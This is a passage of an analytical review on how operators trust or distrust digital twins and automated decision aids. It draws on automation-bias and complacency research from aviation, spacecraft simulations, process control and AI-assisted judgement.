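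Warsinke, Vergari and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to digital twins in *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism*. They asked 24 people to inspect virtual-reality copies of a sweets box, a battery charger and a label printer. Sharper surface textures raised ratings of both realism and quality, while a 400-fold increase in the detail of the copies' shape raised only the quality ratings. Half the participants had seen the real objects beforehand. This made no significant difference, but with only 12 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large one. The copies had no data link to the real objects, and the researchers did not measure trust. Still, the results suggest that sharp surface textures can make an object seem real even when its shape is crude.

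### A live link to the machine

A pump's digital twin displays measured flow and temperature alongside the model's estimate of wear and forecast of remaining life. All four numbers change as the pump runs. An operator who finds that the displayed flow matches the flow in the pipe may trust the wear estimate and the forecast just as much.

The closest experimental evidence concerns how well people follow a live display. Smallman and St. John found that users often missed changes that had happened during an interruption. In a busy situation, users could be close to chance at detecting changes even while watching, and they overestimated how many they would spot. A tool that listed the changes in a table cut response times by up to 80 per cent and eliminated misses. An instant replay left users worse off than having no tool, because they missed new changes while watching the old ones, although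 many participants and specialists had expected it to help. A live picture can therefore make people feel better informed than they are, but this evidence does not establish whether it also makes them trust a model's recommendations.

A live link can also make the twin's agreement with the data look more impressive than it is, because the twin keeps adjusting itself to the data. Suppose the pump vibrates at a steady 2.0 millimetres per second, and a fault makes the sensor read 3.6. The twin expects no change from one day to the next, and each day it moves its estimate halfway towards the reading:

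| Day | Actual vibration | Sensor reading | Twin's prediction | Gap between prediction and reading | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

An operator who opens the screen on the fourth day sees a prediction of 3.4 and a reading of 3.6, and may conclude that the twin models the pump accurately. The large gap on the first day was a useful warning, but it has almost disappeared. A slow sensor drift would give no such warning. If the reading rose by 0.05 a day, the gap would never exceed 0.1, even after a month, when the sensor would be off by 1.5.

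### Advice and evidence from the same sensors

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin of a research reactor at Purdue University. Its interface combines live plant data with the twin's outputs, and a separate panel shows the likely consequences of a problem and the twin's recommended actions. Users can also apply an action to a testbed. An operator can conveniently read the advice and the supporting data in one place, but the data may not be an independent check on the advice. The pump's raw vibration data have the same problem, because they come from the sensor that feeds the twin.

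Suppose that a twin and the operator's screen use the same sensors. Of the twin's 100 recommendations, 10 are wrong, six because of faulty sensors and four because of mistakes later in the calculation. An operator who checks every recommendation against the sensor data on the screen can catch at most four of the errors. In the other six cases the data match the wrong advice, so the check may make the operator more confident in it. Experiments could measure how often operators realise that the twin and the screen share sensors, and give the agreement less weight as a result.

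Ulrich, Oncken and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations*, consider the extreme case of operators who run a nuclear reactor from far away, over communication lines that may fail or be attacked. They argue that the screens should show how reliable each signal is and help operators compare sources that disagree. They also propose two digital twins to help check the signals. One, at the operations centre, would compare incoming readings with the reactor's history and predicted condition. The other, at the reactor, would test incoming commands before the reactor carried them out.

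In that design, a twin could expose a bad signal because its prediction would come partly from physics and past data. It would lose this advantage if it kept adjusting itself to the signal, as the pump's twin did in the table. Ulrich and colleagues also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor led the automation to override the pilots as they tried to pull the nose up. The crashes are therefore evidence of the harm one sensor can do, not of pilots trusting the automation too much.

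### Forecasts of options that nobody tries

Operators could learn to doubt a digital twin when it recommends keeping a pump running, yet remain too ready to accept its recommendations for repair, because the first kind of error is easier to notice. If the twin wrongly recommends keeping a pump running, the pump fails and everyone notices. An unnecessary bearing replacement looks just like a necessary one unless somebody takes the old bearing apart. If the twin recommends ten replacements and only four are necessary, the operator still sees ten healthy pumps.

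This argument is based on how people learn about a twin. In the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every trial, so we can't tell from its results what happens to trust when one kind of error stays hidden.

Companies face the same difficulty when they evaluate a twin. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run on polymer production lines in the car industry since 2023. A twin predicts results such as a part's dimensions, and a control program trained on the twin proposes machine settings. The system improved a standard index of process stability by 28 to 45 per cent compared with "uncontrolled" operation. But the company calculated the uncontrolled figure by running the twin with the settings actually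 used. On average, the twin predicted the direction of change correctly 78 per cent of the time. If the twin underestimates how stable uncontrolled production would be, the improvement will look too large and the case for trusting the system will look too strong.

### What people say about twins

*Trust me, I'm a twin?* (2025), a University of Bath brief on the automotive, aerospace and marine engineering sectors, found that participants generally viewed digital twins positively and reported high trust in them, even for applications that are not yet feasible. The brief treats this as a possible tendency towards overtrust and advises organisations to base discussions on what a particular twin can do and how its developers built and validated it.

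The finding is suggestive because a twin that doesn't exist has no record of performance to earn trust. But participants may have meant only that they would trust such a twin once it worked. The brief's published summary gives neither the number of participants nor the questions. The brief may draw on an online survey that Stead publicised for a Bath project in *Trust in Digital Twins Survey, Bath Uni*. That survey closed on 31 January 2025 and was open to anyone who worked with twins or in a field that could use them, including managers. If it was the source, participants volunteered, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so.

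The University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that experts from universities, industry and government met to identify the risks of digital twins of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites. They named over-reliance on automated outputs, poor data, and models that nobody checks against the real asset. They also thought a lack of skills affects how far people trust twins. The resulting policy brief recommends that government and standards bodies set minimum requirements for data and clarify who is legally and operationally accountable, with the strictest rules where a wrong output could kill people, cut essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage. It also recommends that owners keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly compare their models with the real asset.

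The policy brief reports expert judgement, so it can't show how common over-reliance is. Its proposals could increase or reduce reliance, depending on how a plant applies them. Operators who know they are accountable for the decision have a reason to check the advice. But if managers investigate whenever an operator follows bad advice and never when one ignores good advice, rejecting the twin's advice becomes safer for the operator, even when it is worse for the plant.

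### What operators do with a twin's advice

Opinions about twins in general may not predict what an operator does with a particular recommendation. Experiments with actual twins often test something else. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2025), for instance, tested whether rehearsing on a digital twin made people faster at assembling radio antennas with a remotely driven rover. One group drove only the physical rover, while the other first practised once on its twin. The twin was used only for practice and gave no advice that participants could wrongly accept.

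Ulrich and colleagues planned an experiment closer to the problem. Operators would supervise a simplified simulated reactor with the help of emulated twins, with researchers playing the twins' part behind the scenes. When something went wrong, the operators would have to work out whether the cause was a cyberattack, a lost connection, a failed sensor or controller, or a broken component. The 2023 paper reports no results.

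Gu and colleagues' company normally scores each new control program before using it. Half the weight in the score goes to an "operator-trust term", which penalises programs for proposing settings that differ from the ones operators already use. When the company switched this penalty off during a six-month evaluation at one plant, operators overrode 23 per cent of the programs, although all of them had met the company's standards for accuracy and stability.

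The evaluation covered only 15 programs, and 23 per cent does not match a whole number of them, since three overrides would be 20 per cent and four would be 27. Gu and colleagues give no override rate for the same plant with the penalty switched on, and their figures come from internal dashboards without an outside audit. It is also unclear whether the operators were wrong. They may have rejected good settings for being unfamiliar, or noticed a problem that the tests had missed.

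The company's remedy, penalising the program for departing from the operators' habits, can reduce overrides without improving anyone's judgement of when the system is right. A program that copied the operators exactly would incur no penalty, but it would add nothing to what they already do. The penalty may also screen out the most helpful advice, since a twin can improve on the operators' settings only by proposing different ones.

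None of these three studies reports a test in which operators received a known mix of right and wrong advice from a working twin and researchers counted how often they followed each kind. Without such a test, researchers can't say how often operators accept a twin's errors, or whether they accept them more often than errors from other kinds of automation.

### Controllers that operators switch off

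Process plants have long used model predictive control, which is closely related to a digital twin that gives advice. A computer uses a model of the process to adjust all its inputs together, accounting for how they affect one another. It usually makes these adjustments without an operator. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) reports that operators sometimes switch such controllers off because they don't fully understand or trust the controllers' actions. The review cites several earlier works for this but gives no figures on how often it happens.

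Shahab and colleagues point to operators' experience with traditional control loops, where one controller holds one reading at its target and an operator can easily see why a valve opened. A predictive controller might reduce the flow of cooling water while the temperature is still high, because it has also changed the feed and predicts that the temperature will fall. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like a mistake. If the operator switches the controller off and the plant stays stable, the decision seems justified, although the plant might have done better with the controller on. Undertrust, like overtrust, can therefore persist because people never see the result of the other choice.

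Switching a controller off can also be the right decision. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) explains that control gets worse as a plant ages and the controller's model becomes outdated. A twin's model becomes outdated in the same way. Engineers can update the controller's model by deliberately disturbing the plant and recording its response, but this disrupts production and gives operators more to monitor, so plants have a reason to delay it. An operator who switches off a controller with an outdated model may be right to distrust it, but a count of switched-off controllers would include such cases along with those where the operator rejected a good controller.

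One training system tries to teach operators to recognise when a controller is wrong. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes software for air-separation plants, which split air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. A module called the "troublemaker" runs a controller in one of ten modes, chosen at random. The controller decides correctly in one mode and makes various mistakes in the other nine. In one example, it correctly raises one flow from 18,000 to 19,000 cubic metres an hour but fails to bring two related flows to their targets, and the process starts to fluctuate. By default the trainee goes on trusting the controller. To succeed, the trainee has to recognise a fault, take control before the safety alarms go off and bring the plant to a safe state.

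This exercise makes trainees judge the controller by its behaviour, as an operator must in a real plant, but the proportion of faults is very different. If all ten modes are equally likely, a trainee who always takes control will be right nine times out of ten without learning to recognise anything. In a plant whose controller is usually right, the same habit would be severe under-reliance. A fairer exercise would include many more sessions in which the controller makes odd-looking but correct moves.

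### When the model visibly misses

Errors are easier to see in a digital twin than in many other aids, because the screen can show a prediction next to the actual reading. In a review, Shahab and colleagues describe a study in which people used a model that explained its predictions to diagnose faults in lithium-ion batteries, including sensor failures, overheating and short circuits. Users often noticed that the predictions did not match the battery's actual condition, and their trust fell despite the explanations. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the users may not have understood the model's limitations, and that trust might recover with longer use.

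However, a loss of trust after real errors isn't necessarily undertrust. If the model was often wrong, users were right to expect less of it. To show undertrust, researchers would have to compare users' expectations with the model's accuracy, or find that users rejected correct diagnoses too often.

The errors that operators can see may also have little to do with the recommendation. The pump's twin might always predict a water temperature two degrees too high because of a poor assumption about the weather, yet still estimate bearing wear well. An operator who sees the wrong temperature every day may start to ignore the twin's recommendations about the bearings. If another twin predicted the temperature perfectly but the wear badly, its operator could trust those recommendations too much. Both operators would be judging the whole twin by the part that is easiest to check. They could avoid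 these mistakes by judging each part separately, but only if they learn how each part has performed.

### Distrust as an obstacle to adoption

Companies that sell twins tend to worry about too little trust. *A Digital Twin Trust Framework for Industrial Application* (Trauer, Schweigert-Recksiek and colleagues, 2022) starts from the view that lack of trust is one reason industry has been slow to adopt twins. The researchers came from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, which builds and sells twins. They cite an earlier survey of 61 people in industry that placed "setting realistic expectations and trust" among the ten most important obstacles.

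The framework draws on interviews with ten experts from nine companies, conducted between July and September 2021. Most had doubted twins at some point and said that colleagues had also distrusted twins. A vice president at an aerospace and defence company described people in traditional fields, such as construction, who complain about the accuracy of models and consider simulation "just a gimmick". The interviewees all had experience with twins, which may help explain why they sound more sceptical than the participants in the Bath brief. The two groups may also have had different things in mind, since a person can believe in the future of twins and still doubt the one at work.

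Trauer and colleagues make seven recommendations. Suppliers should explain the twin, share an economic incentive with its users, proceed in small steps, protect intellectual property and data, prove their quality, use a uniform software environment and document their work. The paper attaches 20 concrete measures to these recommendations, including some from app stores, such as customer ratings and refunds.

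Much of this addresses trust between companies. A buyer may fear that a supplier will leak its designs or abandon the product after the sale, and a refund or a shared incentive can ease that fear. Neither helps the pump's operator decide whether to replace the bearing tonight. An explanation of the twin's limits would help the operator more, as would evidence of how often it has been right. Yet when the interviewees rated how much each recommendation would increase trust, the top three were explaining the twin, sharing an incentive and providing a uniform environment, and did not include proof of quality.

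Measures that raise trust regardless of how well the twin performs will help where people underrate a good twin and do harm where they overrate a poor one. Trauer and colleagues recognise the danger of overrating a twin, giving the example of an engineer who accepts its optimised design without checking the assumptions and data, and ends up with a part that is needlessly heavy-duty or that fails. But their recommendations aim to create trust, and their framework cannot measure whether a user has too much. Some of the 12 Siemens experts who evaluated the framework asked for such a measure. On average, the 12 experts found it useful and applicable, although nobody had yet used it in a real project.

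Slow adoption is also weak evidence of distrust, because manufacturers that trust digital twins may be unable to adopt them for other reasons. D'Amico, Addepalli and Erkoyuncu (2023), in *Industrial Insights on Digital Twins in Manufacturing*, analysed 99 survey responses and interviewed 14 experts from ten British organisations, most of them in defence. They found that the main obstacles were a lack of expertise, a lack of funding and systems that could not exchange data.

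## Automation bias and complacency

An operator who trusts a digital twin too much can still catch its mistakes by looking at the evidence. Failing to do so is called automation bias or complacency. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. Both terms come from research on aircraft and control rooms, where pilots and students worked with simpler aids than a digital twin.

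### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as an operator accepting a digital twin's recommendation to keep a pump running without checking the vibration data. Since the twin is usually right, the shortcut usually saves time and does no harm.

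An omission error occurs when an operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose a pump's bearing is failing and its vibration has been rising for ten days, but the digital twin shows no warning. Before the plant had a twin, the operator looked at the vibration trend every morning. Now the operator waits for the twin to raise an alarm and misses the rise.

An operator makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. For example, a digital twin might wrongly recommend replacing a pump bearing immediately, even though the vibration has been flat for weeks and the pump sounds normal. An operator who stops the pump without considering either sign has made a commission error.

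Digital twins blur the distinction between following wrong advice and missing a problem that the aid did not flag. The aids in the early experiments mostly stayed silent until something happened, but a twin may display "keep running" all day. If a bearing is failing, an operator who follows that advice has made both errors. Anyone counting errors made with a twin has to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

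Both kinds of error require evidence that the operator could have used. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the same action can therefore be automation bias in one case and an ordinary mistake in another. If a drifting sensor makes the raw data agree with the twin's wrong advice, and nothing else suggests a fault, an operator who follows the advice has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

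### Experiments with pilots and students

A 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, gave early evidence of automation bias. During an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of these pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

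The 1998 study involved 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. In the simulator, the automation sometimes failed to carry out a change of altitude, heading or radio frequency, and pilots could detect these failures only from their instruments. They missed about 55 per cent of them. The cockpit computer also gave a false engine fire warning, and pilots shut the engine down even though the other engine instruments were normal. Many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

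Nobody flew the same flights without the automation, so the study cannot show how many of the failures the pilots would have missed anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added that comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight trials on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

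| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 40% of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without the aid almost never missed these events, so the task itself was not too hard. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

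The results came from students on a basic simulator, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented them as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid also improved the students' overall score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. A plant that removed a similar aid to prevent automation bias would end up with more errors. Removing it could still be justified if the errors it caused were much more serious than the ones it prevented.

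The students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, but it announced 94 per cent. By the usual standard of calibration, they trusted it too little, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The experiment did not show whether people followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges or because they had looked and given the aid more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that described what both the aid and the gauges indicated. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale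 from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, with other students, produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors have probably failed to look at the other evidence. The scenarios support this only in part. In the aircraft scenario, the average leaning was near zero, but many students clearly favoured one source or the other. The students also received exact reliability figures, which a pump's operator rarely has.

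The nuclear scenario suggests that some commission errors may reflect a preference for action rather than automation bias. When one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other indicated nothing wrong, students tended to follow the source indicating a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. An operator who follows a digital twin's incorrect recommendation to replace a bearing immediately may likewise prefer acting to waiting, and might have acted just as readily on a gauge reading. To distinguish this preference from automation bias, researchers would also need cases in which the twin recommends waiting and the gauges indicate a need for action.

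Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice. Participants followed it more when it was negative about people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Pump maintenance has little in common with judging people, but operators could be selective in a similar way. An operator who already suspects that a bearing is failing might immediately accept a recommendation to replace it, but question a recommendation to keep the pump running.

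### Complacency and attention

Complacency researchers usually asked people to monitor an automated process alongside other work, and measured how well they caught its failures. Automation bias researchers gave people a decision aid and counted their wrong decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

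Automation bias and complacency can still occur separately. An operator who ignores the vibration data for a year, despite the plant's sensible rule of checking them weekly, is complacent even if the twin is right all year and no error results. Another operator might check the data every week, see that they contradict the twin, and follow the twin's advice anyway, which is a commission error despite sufficient checks. The two overlap when an operator skips a check that would have exposed wrong advice.

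Complacency and automation bias also differ in when they occur. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had to divide their attention between several tasks. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as looking for cancer in medical images, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Jovchevski and colleagues cite.

Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation starts from the limits of attention. The pump's operator has other machines to watch, and time spent on the pump's vibration data leaves less for them. Because the twin already monitors the pump, the operator can shift some attention to the other machines. How much depends on the person, the situation and the automation, including how reliable the twin has seemed so far.

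While the twin is right, operators can shift their attention elsewhere without harm. Each correct recommendation raises their trust and makes the next check seem less necessary. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as a feedback loop in which people check less, nothing bad happens, and they learn to check even less.

An operator's inattention leads to an error only when the twin is wrong, and the type of error depends on how the twin fails. If the twin fails to flag a worn bearing, the operator doesn't notice the rising vibration and leaves the bearing in place, which is an omission error. If the twin recommends an unnecessary replacement, the operator doesn't notice that the vibration is flat and replaces the bearing, which is a commission error.

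When an operator notices a failure, the opposite loop begins, in which the operator trusts the twin less and checks it more. On this account, a failure that nobody notices does not restore attention. Operators usually don't notice that a repair was unnecessary, so a twin that keeps recommending such repairs could make them steadily less attentive.

Researchers disagree about what drives automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues emphasised people's tendency to save mental effort, while Parasuraman and Manzey gave a larger role to overtrust. Overtrust alone cannot explain the 1999 results, because the students rated the aid as less reliable than it was. The tendency to save effort is a better explanation, since the students had to control a joystick while watching the gauges and the map.

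### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues tested whether skipped checks cause all commission errors. If they do, a plant could prevent these errors by making operators open the data. The task was much closer to the pump's case than the flight simulators were. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 worked without help. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and in two of these groups it also recommended actions or carried them out once the student agreed.

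To check a diagnosis, students clicked on tank levels, flow readings or graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers recorded these clicks and had worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis.

In one study, 42 students diagnosed faults with an aid and 14 worked without help. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Although the researchers had told students to check every diagnosis, 18 of the 42 with an aid accepted the wrong one. Of the 14 without help, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

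Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the data they needed and followed the aid even though the data clearly contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas those who missed it spent the usual time. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. However, the students who caught the error may have slowed down because they had already noticed something wrong, so the timings alone do not show that the others were inattentive.

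The second experiment tested this more directly. A new group of 88 students did the same task with an aid that could also carry out repairs. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

| What the student had done | Students |
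|---|---|
| Skipped some of the necessary data | 6 |
| Opened all the data but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Opened all the data and knew that they contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The flow had actually been much too low. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

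The result rests on very few people, and inattention isn't the only possible cause. The three students may have paid attention to the flow reading but seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire that did not exist. Manzey and colleagues had considered biased reading unlikely after the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings unambiguous. But all three errors about the flow supported the aid's diagnosis, which expectation would explain better than inattention. Either way, anyone relying on a log of opened screens would wrongly conclude that these students had checked the advice properly.

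The second experiment also tested the two feedback loops. Half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had not seen an early failure checked 92 per cent of the necessary data, while those who had seen one checked 97 per cent. The latter group's trust slowly recovered as the aid went on giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking the data.

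The evidence gave less support to the idea that success makes people careless. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the final, wrong one than students who had seen five. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits normally develop over months or years, while their sessions lasted a few hours. An operator who has used a twin for three years may have become much more careless than these students, or may have learned which checks are worth making.

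### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In the weak form, people follow the automation without consulting readily accessible evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the automation anyway. A pump operator who replaces a bearing on the twin's recommendation without opening the vibration data shows the weak form. One who opens the data, sees flat vibration and concludes that the bearing is fine, but replaces it because the twin recommended it, may show the strong form.

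The philosophers distinguish weak from strong automation bias because they think the two involve different moral failings. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence when the stakes are high, and the strong form as a kind of deference, in which people give the machine's judgement more authority than their own because it comes from the machine. They accept that deference can be rational, for example when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check.

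Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. This made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

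Four of the 11 students who made the error are hard to classify, because they opened all the data but could not report them correctly. They had consulted the evidence, so they do not fit the weak form, but they did not know what it showed, so they do not fit the strong form either. Only one student clearly fitted the strong form. Manzey and colleagues' own division into incomplete checking, inattentive reading and knowingly discounting the evidence covers all 11.

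The weak form is hard to apply because it is unclear which evidence counts as accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues include information that a person with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory, but exclude information that would take unreasonable effort or expense to obtain. An operator who doesn't open the vibration data therefore shows weak automation bias, while one who doesn't stop the pump for an inspection probably doesn't. If an operator could have listened to the pump only by leaving another machine unattended for ten minutes, whether not listening is bias depends on how much checking one can reasonably demand.

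An operator can also have a good reason to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose an operator has disagreed with the twin 20 times about similar bearings, and the twin was right 17 times. The twin now recommends replacing a bearing. Its vibration is flat and the operator thinks it is fine, but the operator replaces it anyway, and the old bearing turns out to be sound. The operator followed wrong advice despite knowing of contrary evidence, but doing so was sensible given the twin's record.

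Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that experts who defer to an AI may simply lack confidence in their own judgement. They reply that overtrust depends on how good the system is, regardless of the person's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's data underrepresent people with irregular incomes, yet accepts its high-risk rating of such an applicant because it has usually been right. The officer has a specific reason to doubt that rating. A pump operator would be in the same position if they knew that nobody had validated the twin for the current heatwave.

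The reply works for people who have such a reason, but the operator with the record of 17 out of 20 had none. The same problem arises in the pathology study, where experts who gave up a correct estimate (38 cases) may have reasoned in exactly the same way as those who gave up a wrong one (29 cases). They did not have the correct answer, which is all that separates the two groups. A better test is whether deferring to the AI made estimates worse overall. It did, slightly, but chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

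An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, also cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing different sources of advice. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label can outweigh people's own judgement. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether they were wrong to follow the advice, since they may have assumed that the AI knew something they did not.

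### Whether the terms explain anything

Judging from the outcome who was biased is part of an older dispute over terms such as complacency. In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel argued that these terms are "folk models", which replace one familiar word with another without explaining the process behind it, and which no observation could prove wrong. Suppose an investigator concludes that a pump operator missed a worn bearing through complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed bearing, the explanation is circular. The investigator also knows which of the day's hundreds of readings mattered, but the operator did not know this at the time.

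The label "automation bias" does not show how long operators had to decide or what else they could have consulted. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators had followed the system's threat classification despite seeing that some displays were wrong. This could be strong automation bias, but even on Jovchevski and colleagues' account, it would not count as automation bias if the operators had no reasonable chance to verify the threat.

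Moray and Inagaki made a more precise objection in 2000. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. If the best schedule for the pump is one check per shift, and a sudden fault destroys the bearing within an hour, the operator can miss it without being complacent. To show complacency, researchers need a standard for optimal checking and evidence that the person checked less than that.

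Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, mainly defending the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening around one). They argued that many experiments support these concepts and that researchers can measure them separately from performance. The same defence holds for complacency and automation bias wherever researchers measure people's checking of the automation separately from the errors it is supposed to explain.

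The best experiments do this. In the 1999 study, the researchers chose the critical events in advance and compared students with and without an aid, so hindsight does not explain the higher error rate. As Moray and Inagaki had demanded, Manzey and colleagues listed the readings needed for each fault and compared the students' clicks with the list. Their results also tested an explanation for commission errors and partly contradicted it. Earlier studies had suggested that most people who made these errors had skipped checks, but most of those who made them in the first experiment had not.

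Moray and Inagaki's demand is still only partly met. The list describes what a complete check of a diagnosis includes, but not whether one is worth making every time. The experiment settled that question by instructing participants to check every diagnosis. An operator whose twin has been right for three years, and who has four other machines to watch, might reasonably check less, and the list provides no way to determine how little checking would count as complacency.

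Dekker and Hollnagel's objection also applies to using the terms to explain a single accident. A report that attributes a missed worn bearing to "automation bias" adds little to the fact that the operator relied on the twin and the twin was wrong. To support the diagnosis, investigators would need to find out which data the operator opened and took in, how much time the operator had to check the data, and how often operators missed worn bearings before the plant had a twin.

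## What makes people more likely to follow wrong advice

The two spacecraft experiments by Manzey and colleagues used nearly the same task, but 43 per cent of the students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis in one and 13 per cent in the other. Researchers have looked at the aid, the task and the person for reasons behind such differences. Several recent experiments have done so with AI advice, with participants ranging from online workers to surgeons, but none used a digital twin.

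### How often the aid is wrong

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to miss a digital twin's errors when those errors are rare. In the spacecraft simulation, seeing the aid fail early made students more likely to catch its final error, but a longer run of correct diagnoses made no difference.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested first impressions on a much larger scale. They showed 2,784 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions "according to the AI", which the workers had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, which let them decide where the errors would fall. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half.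 Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four of them with a wrong figure.

Workers who started with three errors later accepted about as many wrong figures as those who started with none. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers either already held firm beliefs about AI or judged each table separately. Some may also never have noticed the early errors, and so could not learn from them. Beck and colleagues also cite a contrasting 2021 study, in which Nourani and colleagues found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A supplier who demonstrates a digital twin on its best cases would likewise show users its strengths first.

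A more reliable twin will usually do less harm, even if people catch a smaller share of its rare errors. Suppose one twin is wrong in 20 of its 100 recommendations and its operators accept 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so they make eight mistakes. If another twin is wrong in only two of 100, and its operators are so used to it being right that they accept both, they make only two mistakes.

### The effort of rejecting advice

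Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one. This second group rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when doing so takes effort.

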